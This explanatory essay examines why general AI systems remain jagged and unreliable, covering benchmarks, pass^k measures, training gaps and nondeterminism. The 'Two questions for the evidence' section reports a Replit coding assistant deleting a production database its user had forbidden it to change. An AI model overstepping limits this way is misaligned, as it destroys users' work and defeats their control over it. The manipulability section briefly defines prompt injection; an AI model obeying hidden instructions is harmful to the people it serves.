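# Generality without reliability: how broadly capable AI systems can still be brittle, easily manipulated and dependent on people

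## What generality and reliability mean, and why they are separate questions

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The strongest models now answer questions, write software, browse the web and work on research mathematics, but they can succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at tasks people find easy. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard University, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The same month, *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had solved 3 of 85 picture puzzles, such as counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, while three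 people averaged 96.1%.

The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which move each point of space to another point by a polynomial formula. It held that if the Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, has the same nonzero value everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that Alpöge's map has a determinant of −2 at every point yet sends three different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with proof-checking software. Still, it is a single counterexample, which a mathematician cited by Smithsonian Magazine rates well below a proof. As for the puzzles, Zhang and colleagues designed them so that one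 look at the picture would not be enough, and the model had no tools.

Examples of specific mistakes also go out of date. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* notes that leading models struggled until recently to read an analogue clock, and around 2023 chatbots were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A list of mistakes is therefore weak evidence about AI systems in general. Evidence that lasts longer requires an explanation of how these systems work and terms whose meanings stay the same as the examples change.

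### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights or parameters, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion of them. During pre-training, developers give the network stretches of text with the last token (a word or piece of a word) missing, and the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses the example of a sentence that breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model gives "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" almost none. A separate program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this across web pages, books and transcripts. The trained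 model writes by picking a token at random according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how a model can gain skill by learning to continue sequences, using the game in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles into order. Bhatia writes each solved game as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The sentence gives the starting board in sixteen symbols, then one symbol for each tile that moves, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. If a model learns to continue such sentences, its next symbol is also the next move. The same method works for computer code, proofs, recipes and anything else that people write down in order, and it accounts for much of the breadth of language models. But this kind of training favours whatever resembles the recorded solutions,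 and no step in it tests a predicted move on an actual board.

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, not to answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on human feedback. Workers compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the best, and the training makes similar answers more likely. According to The Yale Review, companies employ thousands of people for this, often in low-income countries. The feedback makes a model more helpful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model's behaviour depend on what raters liked in the cases they saw.

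Reinforcement learning relies on results instead of ratings. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the good scores. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) explains that this suits mathematics and programming because an answer is right or wrong, and code passes or fails a test. Philosophy and creative writing can't be scored this way. The gains in mathematics have been very large. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on school arithmetic problems, which delighted its makers. Children between nine and twelve scored 60% on the same problems.

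Current systems combine these methods. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, its flagship model of September 2026, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

### What turns a model into an agent

On its own, a language model takes in text or images and returns text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. To make such actions possible, developers connect it to ordinary software called a harness or scaffold. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model returns text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or the harness stops it. An agent is a language model that uses tools in this way, over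 many steps, to complete a task.

The result depends a good deal on the harness. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 inside Claude Code, a harness that let it write and run its own image-processing programs, it solved 43 of the 85 puzzles instead of 3. It took about 14 minutes per puzzle, compared with roughly half a minute for a person.

The harness also manages the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a test in which an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out its own goals. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The harness may not explain the whole gap, because the two runs also used different settings for reasoning effort, but neither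 score measures the model alone.

### Six properties

*Generality* is the breadth of tasks a system performs competently. Any claim about it depends on which tasks one counts and what level of performance one considers competent. Formal definitions of general intelligence often require more than breadth.

*Capability* is what a system can do under good conditions. Researchers usually measure it by a best or an average result. The Jacobian counterexample is evidence of capability in this sense, because the system succeeded once, on one problem, with an expert using it. The number of other attempts that failed doesn't affect whether the counterexample is correct, but it would matter a great deal to someone planning to give the same system the next fifty problems.

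*Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system does what it is capable of, including under changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Its criteria include consistency, which means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. An airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies the identical request on two is inconsistent. Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change, and predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a guide to its success. Part of predictability is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. A well-calibrated agent that claims 80% confidence on a set of tasks should succeed on about 80%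 of them.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure how much damage failures do, which they call safety, but they keep it out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. Separating how often a system fails from how much harm its failures do is useful here too.

*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance after a change that should not matter to the task. A customer-service agent is brittle if it can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan", or if it fails when a database returns the same columns in a different order. Brittleness is a form of unreliability, but a brittle system can still be perfectly consistent if it fails on the second wording every time.

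*Manipulability* is how easily someone can steer a system away from its intended behaviour by choosing what it reads. The attacker may be a user who words a forbidden request so that the model complies, or a stranger who hides an instruction in a web page that an agent will later open. The second technique is called prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements, so an agent could score well on all their tests and still be easy to manipulate.

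*Dependence* is a system's need for people, or for things that people supply, to work at all or to work well. The Jacobian result shows some of its forms. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem, Alpöge had the model work on it, and other people arranged the checking. Choosing the problem may be the hardest part to replace. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking mathematical questions. In everyday use, the most common form of dependence is review. A programmer who reads an assistant's code before accepting it is acting as what Rabanser and colleagues call a "reliability backstop". AI systems also depend on physical infrastructure, which includes chips, electricity and maintenance. A system that could keep that infrastructure running and replace it without human labour would be self-sufficient.

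Two measures make the difference between capability and reliability concrete:

- pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts.
- pass^k is the share of tasks that it solves in every one of k attempts.

With a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As the number of attempts increases, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

### Familiar cases

None of these distinctions is peculiar to AI, and older examples show that the properties can come apart.

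| System | Generality | Reliability | Manipulability | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Narrow: arithmetic | High | Very low: nobody can talk it into a wrong sum | Needs a power source and someone to press the keys |
| Gifted but erratic employee | Broad | Low: excellent one day, careless the next | Varies with the person | Needs a colleague to check the work, but no one to keep them alive |
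| Well-run hospital | Broad: births, fractures, infections, surgery | High | Fairly low: deception is possible, but several people check important decisions | Total: staff, drugs, oxygen, water and power all come from outside |
| AI agent in late 2026 | Broad | Uneven | High | High: people set its tasks, check its work and maintain its hardware |

Two properties are logically independent if a system can be high or low in one whatever its level of the other. The hospital is broad and reliable, the employee is broad and unreliable, the calculator is narrow and reliable, and a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is narrow and unreliable. Dependence is also separate from reliability. A hospital can give reliable care for years and still be unable to function within days if deliveries stop, which wouldn't mean its doctors were incompetent.

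The independence has limits. Brittleness is a kind of unreliability, so a very brittle system cannot also be fully reliable. A system that succeeds at everything, every time, is both capable and consistent by definition. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but say that no current agent is close to that level on realistic tasks. Below it, equally capable systems can differ in reliability. Suppose that two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts, so a table of average scores ranks them as equals. The first always solves the same six tasks in ten and always fails the other four, while the second has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A manager can give the first agent the six tasks it always solves and give the rest to a person, but cannot divide the work this way with the second.

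Generality and reliability are logically independent, but they could still rise together in practice if whatever makes a model more capable also made it more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen much faster. Their evidence comes from two sets of tasks with one harness for each, so it cannot settle the question for every kind of work, but it is enough to show that reliability doesn't automatically come with capability.

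### Two questions for the evidence

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems' broad competence comes from a general ability, which would carry over to tasks nobody trained them for, or from many separate skills. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world, although The Yale Review also quotes him as saying that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, says in The Irish Times that AI has no general intelligence, only "a lot of different skills". A system with many separately trained skills could score the same on a familiar test as one with a single flexible ability, but the two would perform differently on an unfamiliar test.

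A system that makes simple mistakes, such as miscounting the fields in a photograph, can still do serious harm. Unreliability may reduce the danger from plans that need hundreds of steps to go right, but some harms require no long or clever plan. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database after its user had forbidden such changes, an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite as a failure of reliability. The danger also depends on how many attempts a harmful act allows. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs it to be right every time, which is what pass^k measures. Pass@k is the relevant measure when an attacker can easily try a thousand times and needs only one success.

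## Why competence varies so much from task to task

A few impressive examples are a poor guide to what an AI system can do, because its strengths and weaknesses come in combinations that are rare among people. Someone who can do research mathematics can almost certainly count the fields in a photograph, but an AI system that can do the mathematics may fail at the counting. Researchers call such a profile jagged. People have uneven abilities too, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, reserve the word for a profile that differs from the typical human one. A system that was good and bad at the same things as most people would count as smooth.

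### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

People noticed that computers' competence was uneven before there were language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for low-level perception, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without effort and underrate how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is a recent ability, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

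The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment with GPT-4 at the Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly divided 758 consultants into three groups: one without AI, one with GPT-4, and one with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that on creative product work, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. It also reports that on a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, 84.5% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

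The researchers chose the business case because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks are. It does show that professionals can fail to notice such a task, since the two kinds of work seemed similarly difficult. According to Harvard D3's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), the peer-reviewed version came out in March 2026 but the working paper came out in September 2023, so the evidence is older than its publication date suggests.

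In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the term "jagged intelligence" to describe this uneven competence. The same year, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* in Nature. They compared the errors of several families of language models with how difficult people found the same questions. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found hard, but they got some of the easiest ones wrong too, and the newer models had improved mainly on the hard questions. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in a follow-up document, from models including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples were anecdotal, and developers have since replaced all the models involved, so the work is best read as a record of the problem in 2024.

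### A measure of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. They first express each of a model's scores relative to people's scores on the same task. If x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores (how widely people differ), then

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 0 means that the model matches the average person, and a z of 1 puts it one standard deviation above. On some tasks a model is so far beyond people that one score would swamp the rest, so Morris and colleagues clip the scores at a limit C. If C is 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over N tasks:

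J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here zᵢ is the clipped score on task i and z̄ is the average clipped score. J is 0 when a model's score relative to people is the same on every task, even if the model is bad at all of them.

The worked example compares two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, scored out of 15. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

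| Model | Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average z is 0.49. Each of its two scores is about 1.50 away from that average, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has an average z of 1.38 and a J of 0.91. By these measures the newer model is more capable, and it is also smoother because it gained more in visual reasoning than in mathematics.

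Two tasks prove little, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, so a different pair of tests could give the same model a J of almost 0 or a much higher one. The human averages also come from different groups, since people who sit the AIME are already good at mathematics. Each test has a maximum score, so even a model that answered every question correctly would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, which gives a J of about 0.47 despite no weakness on either test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum in mathematics, so most of its room for improvement was in visual reasoning, and improvement there was bound to lower J.

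Testing models on more tasks would help, but someone has to choose the tasks. Morris and colleagues consider lists of cognitive abilities, practical skills, and the things people use AI for. Psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities have ten to twenty main categories, while one European catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. The same model could look evenly competent across the psychologists' categories and uneven across the occupational skills. Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to later research.

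### Gaps in the training data

Training examples cover some tasks far better than others, and a model can fail at easy tasks that they cover poorly. After training on solutions to a million randomly scrambled boards, Bhatia's sliding-tile model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It could not have memorised them, because more than ten trillion boards are possible. But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from finished, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

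The boards Bhatia used for training explain this. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. A child would usually master the nearly finished boards first and struggle with the scrambled ones, which is the reverse of what happened here.

Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this failure. This works easily when a model has one job and someone notices the problem. But developers of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will ask of it, and high average scores give them no reason to suspect a gap.

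### Practice on tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning creates another kind of unevenness, because it strengthens only what developers can score. Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that for a model to practise a task, it must be able to restart the task, make many attempts efficiently and have each attempt scored automatically. Programming and mathematics meet all these conditions, but strategic work and tasks that depend on common sense and knowledge of a particular situation mostly don't. In those areas, a model has to improve through imitation or through skills carried over from other training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, likewise predicts that AI will be much stronger at tasks whose results are easy to verify.

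In a post quoted in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy illustrates the point by contrasting OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbles silly questions, with its paid coding agent Codex, which can spend an hour restructuring a large body of code. The contrast exaggerates how uneven any one model is, because Karpathy himself regards the voice mode as neglected, and people who judge AI by it are judging an outdated model.

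Models can also be weak at tasks whose answers are easy to check. A program can produce any number of jigsaw puzzles and check the solutions instantly, yet August (2026) found leading models "shockingly bad" at them in July 2026. These were one writer's informal tests, but they fit a limit in Karpathy's account. Even when a task can be checked, and so practised, a developer still has to decide that it is worth practising. Companies have more reason to build practice tasks for programming, which customers pay for, than for jigsaws.

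### Weak perception and a human scale of difficulty

Jigsaws also depend on perception, and AI systems still handle images less well than text. One likely reason is that written descriptions of pictures leave out most of what a jigsaw requires. A caption may mention a barn and a field, but it rarely records the exact outline of each shape or which edges would fit together. Results on the picture puzzles of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is partly due to method. Claude Fable 5 did much better once it could write programs to process the images, so it must have been able to use much more of the visual information than its first score implied. Some visual weaknesses, such as difficulty reading clocks, have also shrunk quickly.

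Such failures are surprising partly because people judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes them. Training doesn't ensure that a task that is easy for people will be easy for a network. For example, some earlier language models miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A person sees ten letters, but a language model receives the word as one token or a few, so it must rely on what it learned about spelling to count them. Similarly, a nearly finished board was hard for Bhatia's model because it was so unusual.

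This explains why the mistakes look strange, but they can still do harm. People assign work according to what seems easy to them, so a company will tend not to check the tasks on which nobody expects a failure.

### An experiment with known intermediate steps

Researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires of a large model or whether the model carries them out. Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by training small networks on an artificial game in which every step has a correct answer.

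Each round of the game has a board with five slots and four records, and each record puts a weight into one slot. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer is to predict what kind of board comes next, and only slot 1 matters for this. The board is low if slot 1 totals 1 or less, high if it totals 2 or more, and neutral if it falls in between. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance each of being neutral or high. When it is on, the chances of low and high swap. A good prediction therefore depends on both the current total in slot 1 and earlier rounds.

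Tsiokos trained networks of about 40,000 parameters on the predictions alone, from three random starting points. He then used a probe, a simple classifier, to try to recover each slot's total from the numbers inside the network. The probe succeeded on 97–98% of boards for slot 1, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, whose totals don't affect the prediction, its success rate fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. Those totals may have survived in a form the probe could not read, but training had made the useful total much more accessible than the rest.

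The predictions were excellent on average, with a mean error of at most 0.0003 bits, a unit for the mismatch between predicted and true probabilities. A predictor that ignored earlier rounds scored 0.0135. But on sequences that Tsiokos constructed as tests, the worst predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25. That equals the difference between the correct probabilities with the switch on and off, so it is the error one would expect if the network had the switch in the wrong position.

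Other mistakes clustered around the boundaries between categories. In a later round of the study, the three networks put 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards in the wrong category. More than 90% of these errors involved boards whose slot 1 total was within one twelfth of a cutoff, although such boards make up less than 4% of all possible boards.

Further tests showed that a network can compute something and fail to use it. Tsiokos trained some networks to output the totals as well as the prediction. Connecting those totals to the part that made the prediction cut the number of misread boards by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. The form of the information mattered too. The networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when Tsiokos supplied exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, but 317, 121 and 10 when the same totals were supplied as fractions.

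Later training could also damage a skill that a network already had. Tsiokos took networks that added up the weights correctly in all 1,555 test sequences and trained them further on the prediction alone. After a single step, they got only 393, 5 and 518 of the sequences right. With a learning rate one tenth as large, they got 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553 right.

These results make it hard to attribute all jaggedness to missing data, because the connection and the format mattered even when the training data were identical. Some failures remained after Tsiokos supplied the exact totals, and their cause is unknown. It is also unknown whether large language models develop in the same way. GPT-3 had more than four million times as many parameters as these networks and learned from human writing instead of one artificial game.

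### Why users meet more errors than an average suggests

Even a correct average can mislead users about how often they will meet a weakness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which tasks are points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system has the correct answer at randomly scattered points, an average of λ per unit of length, and must estimate the answer everywhere else. The correct answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which the expected squared difference between two answers equals the distance between the two tasks. A known answer is therefore a better guide to nearby tasks than to distant ones.

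Suppose that a task falls in a gap of length X between two known points. The best estimate lies on a straight line between the two known answers. At a distance d from the left end of the gap, the expected squared error of this estimate is

d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it reaches X/4. Across the whole gap, d averages X/2 and d² averages X²/3, so the average error is (X²/2 − X²/3)/X, or X/6, which means longer gaps have larger errors.

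The average length of a gap is 1/λ, so an evaluator who counted every gap once would calculate an average error of 1/(6λ). But the tasks people bring to the system fall in long gaps more often than in short ones. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span this person experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres.

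The effect is stronger when the known points are scattered at random. The chance that a task falls in a particular gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the average gap around a task is the average of X² divided by the average of X. For random scattering these averages are 2/λ² and 1/λ, which makes the gap around a typical task 2/λ. The average error that users experience is then

(2/λ) / 6 = 1/(3λ)

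This is twice the 1/(6λ) that comes from counting each gap once. Statisticians call this effect the inspection paradox. The two averages differ only because the gaps are unequal.

More data reduces the error without removing this inequality. If λ doubles, the average gap and the average error both halve, and no task becomes harder. But the standard deviation of the gap lengths is 1/λ, the same as their average, so the gaps remain just as uneven relative to their average. For any λ, about 5% of gaps are more than three times the average length, and they contain about 20% of the tasks. On the bridge, doubling the supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but a person would still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. To even out the gaps, developers would have to place new data in the longest ones instead of scattering it.

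Gans does not test the model against a real system, and the factor of two depends on the model's assumptions, including that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Developers can see what people ask for and collect more data on those subjects, which would put users' tasks in short gaps more often than the model predicts. On the other hand, real training data come in clusters, which Gans points out would leave some regions hard even for very large systems. Whatever the exact factor, a benchmark whose questions come mainly from well-covered areas will overstate how well the system performs for its users.

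### Whether jaggedness will last

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, also argues that AI abilities will stay very uneven. The causes above give that view some support, because AI is likely to stay better at tasks that a program can score as long as developers get their largest gains from them. The Decoder mentions rumours from the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", which would extend reinforcement learning to every field, but says that nothing concrete had followed. A working verifier would remove one of the strongest reasons to expect jaggedness to persist.

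Morris and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that jaggedness is temporary. A sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning at its weaknesses until none remained. A less ambitious version of this view requires only that developers keep finding and filling gaps, as they did with clocks.

Results from 2026 support both sides. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC Prize's unfamiliar environments is hard to reconcile with the idea that models succeed only at tasks they have practised. But Claude Fable 5's failures on the picture puzzles show that a leading model still had a severe weakness in July. New examples of failure are also a biased sample, because researchers who design tests for AI systems look for tasks that current models can't do. They would go on publishing striking failures even if models' competence were becoming more even across tasks. Better evidence would come from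 giving several generations of models the same broad set of tasks, with human scores for comparison and enough hard questions that no model reaches the maximum.

How much a model's competence varies depends largely on how far skills carry over from one task to another. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a forum post about models from early 2025, lists simple problems that those models got wrong, including a sliding puzzle. It argues that training on such problems would easily fix the failures, but that the models' other training should already have been enough. If skills carry over poorly, developers must repair each weakness separately and will always miss some. With better transfer, progress in mathematics and programming should eventually raise performance on tasks that nobody thought to train for.

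The two sides may also mean different things by "smooth". In Gans's model, more data reduces the absolute differences between tasks, so an index like J would fall. But the relative differences stay the same, and the remaining errors stay just as concentrated. Someone using the system to draft emails might find the remaining errors too small to notice, while an engineer with a much lower tolerance for error would still have to locate the long gaps.

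## Why the same system succeeds once and fails the next time

Jaggedness is variation in an AI system's performance across different tasks. Performance can also vary between attempts at the same task, even when the system's weights and the wording of the request stay the same.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of this variation is deliberate, because language models pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice depends on chance. At a high temperature, unlikely tokens come up more often, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues point out that some randomness is useful, since a brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time and an agent may need a temperature above zero to reach its best accuracy.

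A language model can produce different text from the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, which should make its output repeatable, partly because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs a vast number of such additions for each token. Its servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. The same request may therefore get slightly different probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one.

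These differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Each token depends on the text before it, so changing one token may change the rest of the answer.

Early choices have larger effects when an agent is using tools. Its first search query affects which web pages it reads, and those pages affect what it does next. Suppose an agent chooses a sound plan nine times out of ten and always succeeds with it, but always fails with its other plan. Its success rate is 90%, and whether it succeeds on a given run depends entirely on that one early choice.

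The effect of such a choice depends on the task. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that reads a request slightly differently will often reach the same outcome in customer service, where only a few actions are valid, but may follow a different search strategy in open-ended web research. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

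### Two systems with the same average

Suppose System A solves the same 90% of its tasks on every attempt and always fails the other 10%. System B has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt, whatever happened on earlier attempts. Both systems average 90% on a single attempt.

If p is the chance of solving a particular task, the chance of solving it k times in a row is p multiplied by itself k times, or pᵏ. The chance of failing every time is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over all the tasks gives the two measures:

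pass^k = average of pᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

System A always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^k and pass@k both stay at 90% however many attempts it makes. System B has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so its chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, and its chance of succeeding on at least one (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%.

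| Attempts | System A, pass^k | System A, pass@k | System B, pass^k | System B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 65.6% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 34.9% | over 99.99% |

These systems suit different work, but a single average doesn't show the difference. System B is better when someone can pick out a correct answer, because four attempts will almost always include one. System A is better for unsupervised work, if its users know which tasks it can do.

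If attempts are independent, any system that averages 90% on one attempt has a pass^4 between System B's 65.6% and System A's 90%. An evaluator can roughly estimate where a system falls in this range by running each task twice. Subtracting the square of the single-attempt average from pass^2 gives the variance of p, which measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks. This is 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09 for System A and 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 for System B.

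### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes the test's 544 prompts, which cover 20 basic skills. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

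The prompts come in 136 families. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Under the main measure, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts at each, so a single mistake in 16 answers means failure. The measure therefore tests both consistency on identical prompts and robustness to small changes.

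Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires a model to succeed every time on a family of prompts. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success per family. The gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on family pass^4, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4 and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

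These scores look less erratic than System B's would. If a model had a 97.8% chance of answering any prompt correctly, it would get all 16 answers right in only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. Its 2.2% error rate means an average of 0.35 mistakes per 16 answers. Since all of them fell in the 7.6% of families it failed, each failed family had between four and five mistakes on average. Like System A, the model had specific weaknesses, but it sometimes answered correctly even there.

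Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. These included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. This is partly because 316 of the exam's 544 prompts include an image. But Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer before answering helped much less with images than with text and symbols. The models could not search the web or run code. Image-processing programs helped considerably with the picture puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, so a product that includes such tools might do better than the exam suggests.

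### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that such a failure would seem absurd. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the exam contains only easy questions that AI systems are known to get wrong, its scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

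Each seed had 20 chances to produce a mistake, and one mistake was enough for it to qualify. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of error, the seed had an 18% chance of qualifying; at a 10% chance of error, it had an 88% chance. A question that the five models always answered correctly could never qualify. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would answer nine in ten families of everyday questions without a mistake and that the exam drew only on the remaining tenth. A score of 85.8% on the exam would then correspond to 98.6% on everyday questions.

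The selection also widens the gap between single-attempt and repeated scores, because it removes questions on which both scores would have been 100%. But it cannot have created the inconsistency, because the same model still answered the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. The leading models are also newer than the five used for screening, so the questions weren't selected for the leading models' particular mistakes.

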